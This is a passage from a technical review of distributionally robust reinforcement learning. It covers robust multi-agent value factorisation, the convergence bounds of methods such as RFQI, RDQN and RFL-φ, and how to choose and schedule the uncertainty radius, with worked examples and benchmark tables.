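Value factorisation deals with both problems. During training, the learner uses all the agents' observations and fits a team Q-function from their individual Q-networks. Afterwards, each agent takes the action with the highest value in its own network. This works if the individual choices together form the team's best joint action. The simplest version, VDN, adds up the individual Q-values. QMIX combines them with a network in which raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. QTRAN learns a separate team Q-function. Up to a common offset, the sum of individual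 values must equal this function at the joint action the agents would choose and be at least as high at every other joint action.

Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026) show in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* that giving each agent its own worst case can break the agreement between individual and team choices. In an invented example, one agent chooses between A, which contributes 10 in hot weather and 0 in cold, and B, which always contributes 4. The other chooses between C, which contributes 0 in hot weather and 10 in cold, and D, which always contributes 4. If each agent considers only its own worst case, they choose B and D for a total of 8, although A and C would total 10 in either weather.

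| Joint action | Team value, hot | Team value, cold | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A and D | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| B and C | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| B and D | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If each agent plans for the weather that is worst for itself, they choose B and D and get a total of 8. Choosing A and C would guarantee a total of 10, because whatever the weather takes from one agent, the other gains.

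Qu and colleagues instead take all the agents' individual values from one shared environment, the worst one for the team. Their uncertainty set is rectangular, so it includes an environment that combines the worst transitions for every joint action. The last column gives the team values in that environment, and agents whose individual values fit it choose A and C.

Their theorem makes the strong assumption that the team value splits between the agents in every environment in the set. In the example, the team value is a sum in both kinds of weather, but the worst case in the last column is not, since $10 + 8$ differs from $4 + 4$, so VDN cannot represent it exactly. QMIX cannot either, because A is better than B when the other agent plays C and worse when it plays D. QTRAN can represent it. So although rectangularity makes the worst case easy to compute, it can also make it harder to split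 between the agents.

### Training and results for robust teams

In practice, the learner computes one robust target for the team, without searching for the shared worst environment, and trains the individual networks through the rule that combines them. For total variation, it also trains a single dual network with RFQI's loss, using the full state and the joint action as input. R-contamination needs no dual network. Both versions assume a fail state, which reduces the R-contamination target to the ordinary team target with a discount factor of $\gamma(1-\rho)$, even when transitions are random.

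Qu and colleagues tested the methods in a simulation of heating and cooling in buildings. They trained on one climate and season and tested on others. The table gives normalised returns, averaged over five training runs. GroupDR is an earlier robust method that trains on several environments.

| Training method | VDN, new season | QMIX, new season | QTRAN, new season | VDN, new season and climate | QMIX, new season and climate | QTRAN, new season and climate |
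|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.877 | 0.895 | 0.816 | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.654 |
| GroupDR | 0.624 | 0.499 | 0.508 | 0.624 | 0.383 | 0.520 |
| Total variation | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.861 | 0.627 | 0.520 | 0.733 |
| R-contamination | 0.869 | 0.911 | 0.825 | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.682 |

Total variation did better than ordinary training in all six comparisons. The clearest gain, about three standard errors, is for VDN when both season and climate change, although GroupDR did equally well there. The gains for QMIX and QTRAN under the same change are about one standard error or less, too small to confirm individually with five runs.

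The other test used StarCraft II, a strategy game, with random noise added to the enemy positions that each agent observes. Small values of $\rho$ raised the win rate of VDN and QMIX, but large values lowered it. Qu and colleagues interpret this as robustness becoming excessive as $\rho$ grows. But they used only R-contamination in this test, so changing $\rho$ had the same effect as changing the discount factor. To separate the effect of robustness from that of a better discount factor, one would have to tune the discount factor of ordinary VDN and QMIX in the same way.

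## Which guarantees survive when neural networks replace tables?

The claim that a robust deep Q-learning method converges can mean three things. The first is that repeatedly applying the exact robust Bellman operator leads to the robust Q-function. The second is that some neural network comes close to that function. The third is that training, with limited data and imperfect optimisation, produces such a network. A designer needs the third guarantee, which is the hardest to prove.

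Lu and colleagues prove that the exact robust operator for RDQN converges. They also prove that if the state space is bounded, then for any tolerance there is a network that this operator changes by less than the tolerance at every state and action. Any such network is within the tolerance divided by $1-\gamma$ of the robust Q-function. For a tolerance of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 10. The proof uses the universal approximation theorem, which states that large enough networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. It doesn't show how large the network must be or how to find its weights, and Lu and colleagues state that they do not prove that RDQN's training converges.

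| Method | Exact operator converges | Good approximation exists | Training finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRQ and DDRQ (Liang and colleagues) | yes | no theory for networks | for tables, with a gap in the proof; only tests for networks |
| RFQI (Panaganti and colleagues) | yes, from earlier theory | assumed, up to a stated error | yes, if every fit reaches its exact minimum |
| RDQN (Lu and colleagues) | yes | yes, for bounded state spaces | no |
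| Variational chi-square method (Mandal and colleagues) | yes, from earlier theory | not assumed; any misfit enters the bound | yes, for linear functions of fixed features |
| RFL-φ (Ghosh and colleagues) | yes, from earlier theory | assumed | yes, if the learner can search all candidate functions |

No row covers a deep network trained by gradient descent, which is what the CartPole, pendulum and trading tests use.

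### How fitting can undo the contraction

The exact robust update shrinks the largest error by a factor of $\gamma$. A learner without a table must then fit a function to the updated values, and the fit can enlarge the error by more than the update shrank it.

An invented example has two states, one action and no rewards, so all true values are 0. The learner can only use functions that give the second state twice the value of the first. The values are therefore $\theta$ and $2\theta$, which are correct when $\theta = 0$. From either state, the next state is the first or the second with probability 0.5 each, and the data contain both states equally often.

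Suppose the learner starts at $\theta = -1$, with values of $-1$ and $-2$. The ordinary target is $0.99 \times (-1.5) = -1.485$ for both states. No available function gives both states this value, and the least-squares fit is $\theta = 0.6 \times (-1.485) = -0.891$. Each round multiplies $\theta$ by 0.891, so $\theta$ converges to 0.

If the uncertainty set is large enough, the worst case leads to the second state every time. The target becomes $0.99 \times (-2) = -1.98$, and the fit gives $\theta = -1.188$. Each round multiplies $\theta$ by 1.188, so after 50 rounds it is below $-5{,}000$. Without the fitting step, both values would be $-1.98$ after one round and $-1.96$ after two, and would keep shrinking towards 0. A total variation radius of 0.19 or a chi-square radius of 0.07 is already enough to make $\theta$ diverge.

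The ordinary update is safe here because the data contain each state as often as the transitions lead to it. The worst-case transitions lead to the second state more often than it appears in the data, and the fit does not correct for the difference.

According to Mandal and colleagues, earlier analyses avoid the problem by assuming that the update remains a contraction after fitting, which restricts the combinations of discount factor and uncertainty set they cover. Under a common version of this condition, no distribution in the set can make any next state more than about $1/\gamma$ times as likely as it is in the nominal environment. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this allows an increase of about 1% relative to the nominal probability. In the running example (10 with probability 0.9, 0 with probability 0.1), the chi-square worst case at radius 0.1 makes the bad outcome 2.34 times as likely, so $\gamma$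 would have to be below 0.43. For the feature-based set of Zhou and colleagues, a sufficient bound on the radius is proportional to $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, and this ratio is about 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

### Freezing the target in blocks

Mandal and colleagues avoid this assumption by freezing the Q-function during each block of training, while they fit the dual variable $\eta$, the scale $u$ and then a new Q-function. The proof compares the new Q-function with the exact robust update of the frozen one. If the two differ by at most $e$ everywhere, a distance of $d$ from the robust Q-function becomes at most $\gamma d + e$ after the block. Over many blocks, the bound on this distance approaches $e/(1-\gamma)$. The proof uses only the fact that the exact robust update is a contraction, which holds for every discount factor $\gamma$ below 1.

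The resulting bound after $T$ blocks is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Q_T - Q^*\rVert_\infty \le \gamma^T \lVert Q_0 - Q^*\rVert_\infty + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\bigg[e_Q + \mathcal{E}_Q + \frac{\gamma}{\mu}\Big(e_{\text{dual}} + \mathcal{E}_\eta + \frac{c}{2}\Big(\mathcal{E}_u + \frac{\mathcal{E}_u^2}{\ell} + \ell\Big)\Big)\bigg].$$

The sampling errors $e_Q$ and $e_{\text{dual}}$ shrink as the blocks get longer. The terms $\mathcal{E}_Q$, $\mathcal{E}_\eta$ and $\mathcal{E}_u$ measure how badly the chosen linear functions fit the robust update, the dual variable and the scale, and more data does not reduce them. Here $\ell$ is the floor on the scale, and $c = \sqrt{1+2\rho}$ as before.

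The number $\mu$ measures how well the data cover the least-covered combination of features. For a table, $\mu$ is at most the share of time the run spends at its least visited state-action pair. With $\mu = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.001 in the dual fit can add 9.9 to the bound.

Choosing the floor involves a trade-off, because a low floor magnifies any misfit of the scale. If the misfit $\mathcal{E}_u$ is 0.1, the innermost bracket sums to 0.3 at a floor of 0.1 and to 10.1 at a floor of 0.001. The neural version uses 0.001, which would be a poor choice by this formula unless its scale network is very accurate.

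Freezing the target does not fix a poor choice of functions. In the two-state example, Mandal's algorithm would clip all values to the range from $-100$ to 100, so $\theta$ could not diverge. But with the largest uncertainty set, the algorithm would still get stuck at values of about $-59$ and $-100$, although the true values are 0. These errors are consistent with the theorem, because $\mathcal{E}_Q$ is 39.6, which makes the bound 3,960. The bound is small only if the functions can fit the robust update of every function the algorithm might produce.

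If the features fit well enough, reaching an error of $\xi$ takes on the order of $\xi^{-6}$ transitions, so halving the error takes 64 times as much data. The exponent is high because the floor $\ell$ has to shrink along with $\xi$, and the gradients grow as $1/\ell^2$. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and a fixed data-collecting policy under which the states visited soon stop depending on the starting state. It requires fixed features, so it does not cover networks that learn their features during training.

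### RFQI's bound and its assumptions

Panaganti and colleagues allow any class of functions, including networks, but assume that the learner finds the exact minimum of each loss. Let $J^*$ be the average robust value of the best robust policy over the starting states and $J_K$ that of RFQI's policy after $K$ rounds. With probability at least $1-2p$,

$$J^* - J_K \le \frac{\gamma^K}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\sqrt{C}\,\big(\sqrt{6\varepsilon_c} + \gamma\,\varepsilon_{\text{dual}}\big)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{16}{\rho\,(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{18\,C\,\log(2|\mathcal{F}||\mathcal{G}|/p)}{N}}.$$

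Here $N$ is the number of recorded transitions, and $|\mathcal{F}|$ and $|\mathcal{G}|$ are the numbers of functions that the Q-network and the dual network can represent. The theorem requires three assumptions besides the fail state.

The data must cover whatever any policy would do in the nominal environment. The share of time a policy spends at a state-action pair, with later steps discounted, may be at most $\sqrt{C}$ times that pair's share of the data. If some policy spends 10% of its time at steep pole angles and only 0.1% of the data come from there, $\sqrt{C}$ is at least 100, and this factor multiplies both the misfit and the sampling term. The condition also applies to bad policies that no one would use, so a dataset recorded by a single skilled controller can easily violate it.

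The class of Q-functions must also be complete, meaning that the robust update of every function in the class is close to some function in the class, with a mean squared difference of at most $\varepsilon_c$. A class can contain the correct Q-function and still be incomplete. In the two-state example, the class contains the correct values, but the robust update of $(-1,-2)$ is $(-1.98,-1.98)$, which has no close match in the class. Enlarging a class can also destroy completeness. In the same example, the class containing only the zero function is complete, but adding the other multiples of $(1,2)$ makes it incomplete.

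Finally, the dual network must be able to represent caps whose average dual loss is within $\varepsilon_{\text{dual}}$ of the loss of the best caps. In the earlier example, this gap was 0.3 for the network that had to output one cap for two state-action pairs.

At $\gamma = 0.99$, these errors greatly loosen the bound. Even with the smallest possible $C$ of 1, a mean squared misfit of 0.01 adds $0.245 \times 10{,}000 = 2{,}450$, while no policy can collect more than 100. RFQI's Q-network has 120,000 weights between its two hidden layers alone, so at 32 bits per weight, the logarithm of the number of functions is about 2.7 million. With a million transitions and a radius of 0.5, this makes the last term, which comes from sampling, about 220 million. Counting functions is crude, and Panaganti and colleagues note that finer measures of complexity could replace it, but these would have to be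 many orders of magnitude smaller to bring the term below 100.

The bound also grows without limit as the radius goes to zero, although the robust problem then approaches the ordinary one. The theory allows caps up to $2/(\rho(1-\gamma))$, or 2,000 at a radius of 0.1. No cap needs to exceed 100, because no next state is worth more than that, and a tighter range would probably keep the bound from growing as the radius shrinks.

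Panaganti and colleagues compare the result with ordinary fitted Q-iteration, which needs a similar amount of data under similar assumptions, apart from the factors for the radius and the dual network. Robustness therefore adds relatively little to a bound that is already very loose without it. The practical version of RFQI differs from the version in the theorem because its optimiser may not reach the minimum and it is restricted to recorded actions.

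### Collecting data instead of assuming coverage

The strongest recent result for general function classes is probably the one by Ghosh and colleagues from December 2025, because it requires no coverage assumption. Their algorithm, RFL-φ, collects its own data in episodes of $H$ steps. In each episode it takes these steps:

1. Fit the dual functions to all the transitions collected so far.
2. Keep every Q-function whose squared robust Bellman error on these transitions is within a tolerance of the smallest achievable one.
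3. Among these, pick the function that predicts the highest return from the starting state, and follow its policy for one episode.

If the prediction is correct, the policy is close to the best robust one. If it is too high, the Q-function must be wrong somewhere along its policy's path, and the new transitions help rule out that Q-function. The agent thus explores where its uncertainty affects the policy.

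The amount of data depends on a quantity $d$ called the robust Bellman-Eluder dimension. Roughly, it is the length of the longest sequence of policies in which each policy can reveal an error that the data from all earlier ones left hidden. Under total variation, the number of steps sufficient for a permitted error of $\xi$ is on the order of

$$\frac{H^5 \min(H, 1/\rho)^2\, d\,\log(|\mathcal{F}||\mathcal{G}|T/p)}{\xi^2},$$

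where $T$ is now the total number of steps. For chi-square, $(1+\sqrt{\rho})^2$ replaces the factor with the minimum. The numbers of states and actions do not appear, so the formula can apply to very large state spaces. But with episodes of 100 steps, a radius of 0.1 and a permitted error of 10, it gives $10^{10}$ steps multiplied by $d$ and the logarithm. Ghosh and colleagues work out $d$ for tables, where it is at most about the number of state-action pairs, and for linear models, where it is about the number of features.

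They still assume completeness, here with no allowance for error, and a dual class that can represent the dual variables. Step 2 is also impractical for a deep network, because no one can check every setting of its weights. The theorem therefore shows how much data is enough for a learner with unlimited computing power.

Two of the printed bounds look wrong. The bound on the total loss over all episodes adds the dual network's error only once, but a misfit that persists should normally add to the loss in every episode. The KL version of the sample bound is proportional to $\rho^2$, so it would require no data as the radius $\rho$ approaches zero, even though learning the ordinary, non-robust problem that remains still takes data. Ghosh and colleagues' 2026 multi-agent paper again separates the misfit between the Q-function and its estimated robust target from the error in the target itself.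 This separation is also useful in practice, because more training on the same targets can reduce only the misfit.

### RDQN's five sources of error

Lu and colleagues divide the error of a single RDQN update further. An update here means a complete fit to fixed targets, like the training between two refreshes of DQN's target network. Its error $\eta$, measured at the worst state and action, is at most the sum of five parts:

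- Fitting error, because even the best network of the chosen size cannot match the robust update exactly.
- Sampling error from the limited number of candidate next states, including the bias from transitions that the feasibility check leaves out.
- Dual-solving error, if Newton's method stops before it reaches the best multiplier.
- Optimisation error, if gradient training stops before it reaches the best fit.
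- Structural bias, because RDQN chooses a separate multiplier for each transition instead of one for each state-action pair.

More candidates, more Newton steps and longer training each reduce a different part of the error, but none of them reduces the structural bias, which raised the worst-case value in the running example from 8.0 to 8.1. A bias of this size at every state and action could raise the learned Q-values by up to 9.9 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

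After $K$ updates, the distance to the robust Q-function is at most

$$\gamma^K \lVert Q_0 - Q^*\rVert_\infty + \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

A second bound limits how much robust value the agent can lose because of this distance. Suppose that all Q-values are within $e$ of the correct ones. The agent may underestimate the best action by $e$ and overestimate another by $e$, so choosing the wrong one loses at most $2e$. If it makes this mistake at every step, the discounted losses add up to at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$. If the agent only approximately picks the action with the highest estimated value, as with an actor network, the shortfall adds to the $2e$ at each step.

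The table gives both bounds for $\gamma = 0.99$, once the effect of the starting guess has faded. With rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100.

| Error per update | Bound on the error in Q | Bound on the policy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2,000 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.0005 | 0.05 | 10 |

With an error of 0.1 per update, the bound on the policy loss is twenty times the highest possible return. The bound is uninformative about the policy unless the error is below 0.005 for every state and action, including those the agent has never visited. Lu and colleagues do not show that RDQN meets any such limit, and one could not confirm it from a replay buffer.

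### What a loose bound is still good for

If every update stays within 0.1 of the exact robust update, the bound on Q rules out the unlimited growth of errors seen in the two-state example. So if the Q-values diverge, some updates must be far from the exact ones, and a designer can look for the cause among the five parts.

Accuracy also matters most late in training, because an error made $k$ updates ago counts only $\gamma^k$ as much as a new one. Reducing the error per update from 0.1 to 0.001 for the last 460 updates lowers the bound on the error in Q from 10 to about 0.2 and the bound on the policy loss from 2,000 to about 40. It therefore makes sense to save the largest batches, the most candidates and the longest fits for the end of training.

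The actual loss can be much smaller than the bound. If all Q-values are too high by the same 10 points, the ranking of actions does not change and the policy loses nothing. The agent also chooses correctly in any state where the best action leads the others by more than $2e$. A network with large errors can therefore still produce a good policy in a task where only a few decisions matter much.

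## What does the radius mean, and how should it be chosen?

The radius should control how cautious the agent becomes. But many standard simulators, including CartPole, contain no randomness, so the radius either has no effect on them or acts in a way that has little to do with changed dynamics.

### When an action has only one possible next state

Suppose an action always leads to the state $s'$ in the nominal environment. Chi-square and KL sets can only reweight next states that the nominal environment produces, so here they contain only the nominal transition. The exact robust target therefore equals the ordinary one, whether the radius is 0.1 or 100.

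A total variation set can still move a share $\rho$ of the probability to the worst state. *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (2025) notes that sets defined by a norm always let the environment reach any chosen states with some probability, and that some authors forbid new next states to weaken the environment. With that restriction, a total variation set also shrinks to the nominal transition.

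| Uncertainty set | Worst-case value when $s'$ is certain |
|---|---|
| Chi-square, KL | $V(s')$ |
| Total variation | $(1-\rho)V(s') + \rho\min_s V(s)$ |
| Total variation, with a fail state | $(1-\rho)V(s')$ |
| Wasserstein, small radius | about $V(s') - L\varepsilon$ or lower |

In the last row, $L$ is how steeply the value falls around the next state $s'$. Only the transport set accounts for what lies near that state.

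With a fail state, a total variation uncertainty set only lowers the discount factor, for example from 0.99 to 0.693 at a radius of 0.3. This leaves the best CartPole policies unchanged, but in LunarLander the bonus for landing comes many steps later, so the lower discount factor greatly reduces its weight.

Liang and colleagues gave DDRQ and RFQI the same radius of 0.3 to make their comparison fair. With exact networks on a deterministic task, that radius would leave DDRQ's target unchanged but cut RFQI's horizon from about 100 steps to about 3. RFQI did poorly in their LunarLander test even though they used its original code. They suspect that the total variation distance is the cause, and the shortened horizon may be the more specific reason.

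### What else could explain the reported gains

These results are derived for exact targets. Yet Liang and colleagues, Panaganti and colleagues, and Cui and colleagues all report that agents trained with f-divergence sets perform better in altered versions of such simulators, so something other than the exact worst case must contribute to this improvement.

Noise in the training environment is one candidate, documented by Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2023) in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*. Their method, EWoK, draws several next states from a simulator and continues from one, favouring those with low values. If all the draws were identical, the choice would make no difference, so in CartPole they add Gaussian noise to the state after each deterministic step. In their continuous control tasks they add it to the action instead, because a noisy state might be physically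 impossible.

When the next state is noisy, the KL radius $\rho$ determines how large a shift in that state the agent is prepared for. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the value changes at a constant rate $L$ across it, the KL worst case lies $L\sigma\sqrt{2\rho}$ below the mean, which corresponds to a shift of $\sigma\sqrt{2\rho}$. At a radius of 0.3 the shift is 0.77 standard deviations, and without noise it is zero.

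Liang and colleagues list their training settings in detail and mention no added transition noise. Random exploration does not add any, because the replay buffer stores the action the agent took, and that action still has only one outcome.

A dual network that gives similar states similar outputs could have a comparable effect. Suppose DDRQ's dual network must output one $\eta$ for two nearby cart states, one that always leads to a next state worth 90 and one that always leads to a next state worth 70. At a radius of 0.3, $c$ is 1.265, and the single-transition objective is highest at $\eta = 90$. The better state keeps its next value of 90, while the other state's falls from 70 to $90 - 1.265 \times 20 = 64.7$. The network has treated the two states as two outcomes of one random transition, and the agent learns to avoid the worse one more strongly than it would with ordinary Q-learning.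 This mechanism follows from the formula, but nobody has shown that it produced the gains on CartPole.

In DR-SAC, errors in the generated next states can play the part of the noise.

Estimation bias could also help. With a single next state, any positive output $\beta$ of an imperfect KL dual network lowers the target by $\beta\rho$. Whether this favours safer actions depends on where the network's errors are largest.

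Simple controls could separate some of these causes. One is to run ordinary fitted Q-iteration with the discount factor $\gamma(1-\rho)$ as a baseline for RFQI. Another, for DDRQ, is to record how far $\eta$ lies from $V(s')$ and whether the gap widens near dangerous states.

### Why a radius does not translate into engine power

In CartPole, a designer can calculate which radius covers a motor with 20% less force. When the pole is upright and still, a push at full force changes the cart's speed by about 0.195 metres per second and the pole's angular speed by about 0.293 radians per second. With 20% less force, these changes are smaller by 0.039 and 0.059. The next table gives the smallest radius that contains this transition if the simulator adds independent Gaussian noise to each measurement.

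| Standard deviation of the noise | KL | Chi-square | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | infinite | infinite | 1 | 0.070 |
| 0.01 | 25 | $1.6 \times 10^{21}$ | 0.9996 | 0.070 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.070 |

The motor weakens by the same amount in every row, but the necessary KL radius differs by a factor of 100 between the two noise levels. Divergences measure a change relative to the randomness already present, so the radius needed to cover a weaker motor depends on the simulator as much as on the motor. Without noise, only a total variation radius of 1 includes the weak motor, and it also includes every other transition.

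The Wasserstein radius depends on the units of measurement but not on the noise. But it cannot be converted into a specific loss of motor force. A radius of 0.07 covers the weaker motor, but it also covers a jump of 0.07 radians (4 degrees) in the pole's angle, far more than any motor could cause in one step.

*Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model* (2024) acknowledges that the "true" uncertainty set is often unknown or ill-defined, and uses a KL set with a threshold fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues also note that the realistic changes in their tests do not fit the KL assumption behind EWoK. They control caution by using the same temperature for every state and action, so the implied radius varies. In the running example (10 with probability 0.9, 0 with probability 0.1), a temperature of 8.8 corresponds to a KL radius of 0.1. If the good outcome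 were worth 20, the same temperature would correspond to a radius of 0.55.

A KL radius can be interpreted as a limit on the average log-likelihood ratio between the changed and nominal dynamics. If the real dynamics were at the edge of a set with radius 0.1 in every state, each observed transition would add 0.1 on average to the logarithm of the evidence for the changed dynamics over the nominal ones. After 30 steps, the evidence would typically favour the changed dynamics by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. A radius of 0.1 thus prepares the agent for changes that someone who knew what to look for could detect within a few dozen steps.

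### When the radius is too large

Suppose the agent can choose between the action in the running example, which is worth 9 on average, and a safe action that always yields 5. Under KL, the agent prefers the safe action once the radius exceeds 0.51, because the probability of the bad outcome can then rise from 0.1 to above one half. It can rise to 0.69 at a radius of 1 and to 1 at a radius of 2.3, after which increasing the radius has no effect.

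Moderate caution of this kind can be useful, as in Cliffwalking, where larger radii led to longer detours from the water. In the gambling game, however, RDQN apparently declined to bet most of the time at the largest radius. An agent becomes passive when doing nothing has a secure value and every useful action carries some risk.

If the agent has no safe option, too large a radius can leave it with no reason to prefer one action over another. In the cart example, a transport radius of 0.07 allows the worst case to tilt the pole by 4 degrees at each step, so the pole passes its 12-degree limit within four steps whatever the agent does. Every policy then has almost the same low robust value, including policies that would cope well with the weaker motor.

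Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, show the trade-off on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using PPO with a KL worst case. Agents trained with small fixed radii performed poorly under perturbations, and agents trained with large ones earned low returns, which Satheesh and colleagues attribute to excessive caution.

But Hopper's simulator is deterministic, so the exact KL target equals the ordinary target at every radius. Another possible explanation is an inaccurate dual network. The network's output $\beta$ should be zero. If it is 5 instead, the target falls by 5 at a radius of 1 and by only 0.5 at a radius of 0.1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a persistent error of 5 per step can lower the learned values by almost 500.

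### Setting the radius from data or by testing

When the nominal environment is estimated from data, the radius can be chosen statistically. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the theory, describes the uncertainty set as all transition probabilities that are plausible given the dataset, and proposes adjusting the radius to the number of observations of each transition. For an action with two possible outcomes and $n$ observations, a standard approximation gives a KL radius of about $1.92/n$ for 95% confidence, or about 0.096 for 20 observations and 0.002 for 1,000.

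This approach suits RDQN's gambling game, where the agent has only five samples from the true distribution, but not a motor that weakens after training, because collecting more data shrinks the radius towards zero and gives no information about later changes. Continuous states are also a problem, since most state-action pairs in the data occur only once and the count $n$ has no direct equivalent.

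The radius can also vary with the situation. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a model to set the radius for portfolio decisions, and the learned radius rises in volatile markets and falls in calm ones. In periods of falling wealth, the method had a Sharpe ratio of 2.03, slightly above that of a neural method with a fixed radius. But each market regime has only 129 test observations, too few to show that such a small difference is real, and the task is not a control problem.

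For control, the most direct way to choose a radius is validation. The designer decides which physical changes are likely, trains agents at several radii and keeps the radius whose agent does best on simulators with those changes. The final test then needs different changes, because the radius was chosen to suit the first set. Returns in the unaltered simulator are a poor guide, as RTD3's portfolios showed. A radius that works for one distance or task is little evidence of what will work for another, so Liang and colleagues' use of 0.3 for both CartPole and LunarLander, which they don't explain, is not a general recommendation.

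A designer who has simulators of the likely changes could also train on them directly, which is called domain randomisation. Wang and colleagues compared EWoK with domain randomisation and noted that domain randomisation has an advantage because it trains on the altered parameters. EWoK still did better on CartPole when the noise level differed from its training value. The case for a radius is strongest when the validation simulators cover only some of the changes the designer fears.

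### Letting the radius grow during training

Satheesh and colleagues treat the radius as a curriculum, a sequence of training tasks from easy to hard. Their method, DR-SPCRL, starts with a small radius and moves it towards a target $\rho_{\max}$ at a pace that depends on the agent. The radius should maximise

$$V_{\text{robust}}(\rho) - \alpha\,(\rho - \rho_{\max})^2,$$

where $V_{\text{robust}}$ is the current policy's robust value and $\alpha$ sets the pull towards the target.

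The rule needs to know how much a larger radius would cost. The KL dual variable $\beta$ gives this cost for one step, as in the tabular case. Summing the discounted costs over all later steps gives $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\bar\beta$, where $\bar\beta$ is the average dual variable. The update is therefore

$$\rho_{t+1} = \rho_t - \zeta\Big(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar\beta + 2\alpha\,(\rho_t - \rho_{\max})\Big),$$

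with step size $\zeta$, and the algorithm keeps the result between 0 and $\rho_{\max}$. In practice it works as follows:

1. Collect experience with the current policy and store it in a buffer.
2. Draw a batch and adjust the dual network to raise the KL formula at the current radius.
3. Compute the robust values and update the policy with PPO, SAC or DDPG, an older actor-critic method.
4. Average the dual network's outputs over the batch and update the radius.

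Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, $\rho_{\max} = 1$ and $\alpha = 1{,}000$. With $\bar\beta = 8.8$, the cost term is about 871. At a radius of 0.1, the pull towards the target is 1,800, so the radius grows. If $\bar\beta$ stays the same, the radius stops growing at 0.56, where the two terms are equal. Satheesh and colleagues' convergence theorem, which assumes a smooth objective, contains a corresponding error. A larger $\alpha$ reduces this error, but longer training does not remove it.

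The exact rule gives odd results whether transitions are random or deterministic. With random transitions, $\beta$ grows without limit as the radius approaches zero. In the running example, it is about 210 at a radius of 0.0001, so the cost term is far larger than the pull, and the radius would return to zero and stay there. With deterministic transitions, the exact $\beta$ is zero, so the radius closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap at each update, regardless of what the agent has learned.

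The dual variable is also an uncertain measure of progress because it scales with the critic's values. Early in training, when those values are near zero, $\beta$ should be small and the radius should grow quickly. As the agent improves and its values rise, the same rule may slow the growth.

Satheesh and colleagues tested DR-SPCRL on four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Humanoid and Hopper) with a target radius of 1. They trained each agent for a million steps with five random seeds, then evaluated it over 100 episodes per setting under perturbations that did not occur in training. These perturbations replaced 10% to 50% of actions with random ones, added noise to the observations, or rescaled each physical parameter by a random factor within 10% to 50% of its nominal value.

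The alternatives included ordinary training, a fixed radius of 1 and a radius that rises linearly. Two more adapted the existing curriculum methods SPACE and ACCEL. Another drew the radius at random, which Satheesh and colleagues call domain randomisation, although it does not vary the physics.

The table gives average returns when the physical parameters change.

| Task and algorithm | Ordinary, ±10% | Fixed radius, ±10% | DR-SPCRL, ±10% | Ordinary, ±50% | Fixed radius, ±50% | DR-SPCRL, ±50% |
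|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 1,468 | 1,517 | 2,339 | 386 | 478 | 935 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 1,625 | 477 | 2,015 | 611 | 293 | 636 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 133 | 132 | 216 | 127 | 128 | 215 |
| Hopper, PPO | 1,083 | 529 | 1,280 | 416 | 267 | 474 |
| HalfCheetah, SAC | 8,130 | 8,067 | 8,666 | 2,192 | 2,193 | 2,642 |
| Walker2d, SAC | 4,130 | 4,001 | 5,212 | 849 | 805 | 1,662 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 142 | 128 | 259 | 130 | 124 | 240 |
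| Hopper, SAC | 1,866 | 1,782 | 2,645 | 502 | 459 | 596 |

DR-SPCRL has the highest return of these three in every row. Across all algorithms and perturbations, it ranked first or second in 154 of 180 settings. It did worse than ordinary SAC on Walker2d and Hopper under the strongest observation noise. Satheesh and colleagues also report an average gain of 24.1%, but they give three different baselines for it: fixed and heuristic schedules in the abstract, those plus non-robust training in the introduction, and the second-best method in the results section.

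The Humanoid gains mean little in practice. DR-SPCRL reached a return of 5,078 with SAC and 10% random actions, so a return of 259 indicates that the robot falls almost at once.

If DR-SPCRL mainly provided robustness, its relative advantage over ordinary training should grow with the perturbation. As the change in the physical parameters increases from 10% to 50%, the ratio of its return to the ordinary agent's rises in six of the twelve task-algorithm combinations and falls in the other six. Better training would explain this pattern at least as well as greater robustness would. Satheesh and colleagues find that DR-SPCRL often learns better than the ordinary agent even before any perturbation. They suggest that worst-case perturbations make the transitions more diverse and improve exploration. But the robust target changes only the value estimates, not the transitions the agent experiences,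 and a KL set cannot add next states to a deterministic simulator.

With SAC, a fixed KL radius of 1 changed the returns in the table by about 10% at most, well within the uncertainty of five seeds. That radius would be severe in a random environment, but the derivation predicts such a small change when transitions are deterministic. With PPO, the same radius cut returns on Walker2d and Hopper heavily, which suggests that the PPO implementation caused the drop rather than the uncertainty set.

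If a radius of 0 and a radius of 1 give nearly the same SAC agent, a schedule that moves between them should also make little difference. DR-SPCRL's advantage with SAC therefore needs another explanation, and the published comparisons do not provide one. Satheesh and colleagues also found that changing $\alpha$ or the step size tenfold hardly affected robustness. They regard this as a strength, but it would also happen if the radius had little influence.

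## Do the agents stay reliable on perturbed control tasks?

Most tests of these methods are perturbation sweeps. Researchers train an agent in the nominal environment, fix its policy, then gradually change one feature of the environment and record the average return at each setting. An ordinary agent's return often falls steeply once the change is large enough. A robust agent's return should fall less, ideally without being lower in the nominal environment.

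Robust agents usually did better than ordinary ones in the published sweeps. The reported gains range from about 6% to almost tenfold, and many occur under changes outside the uncertainty set.

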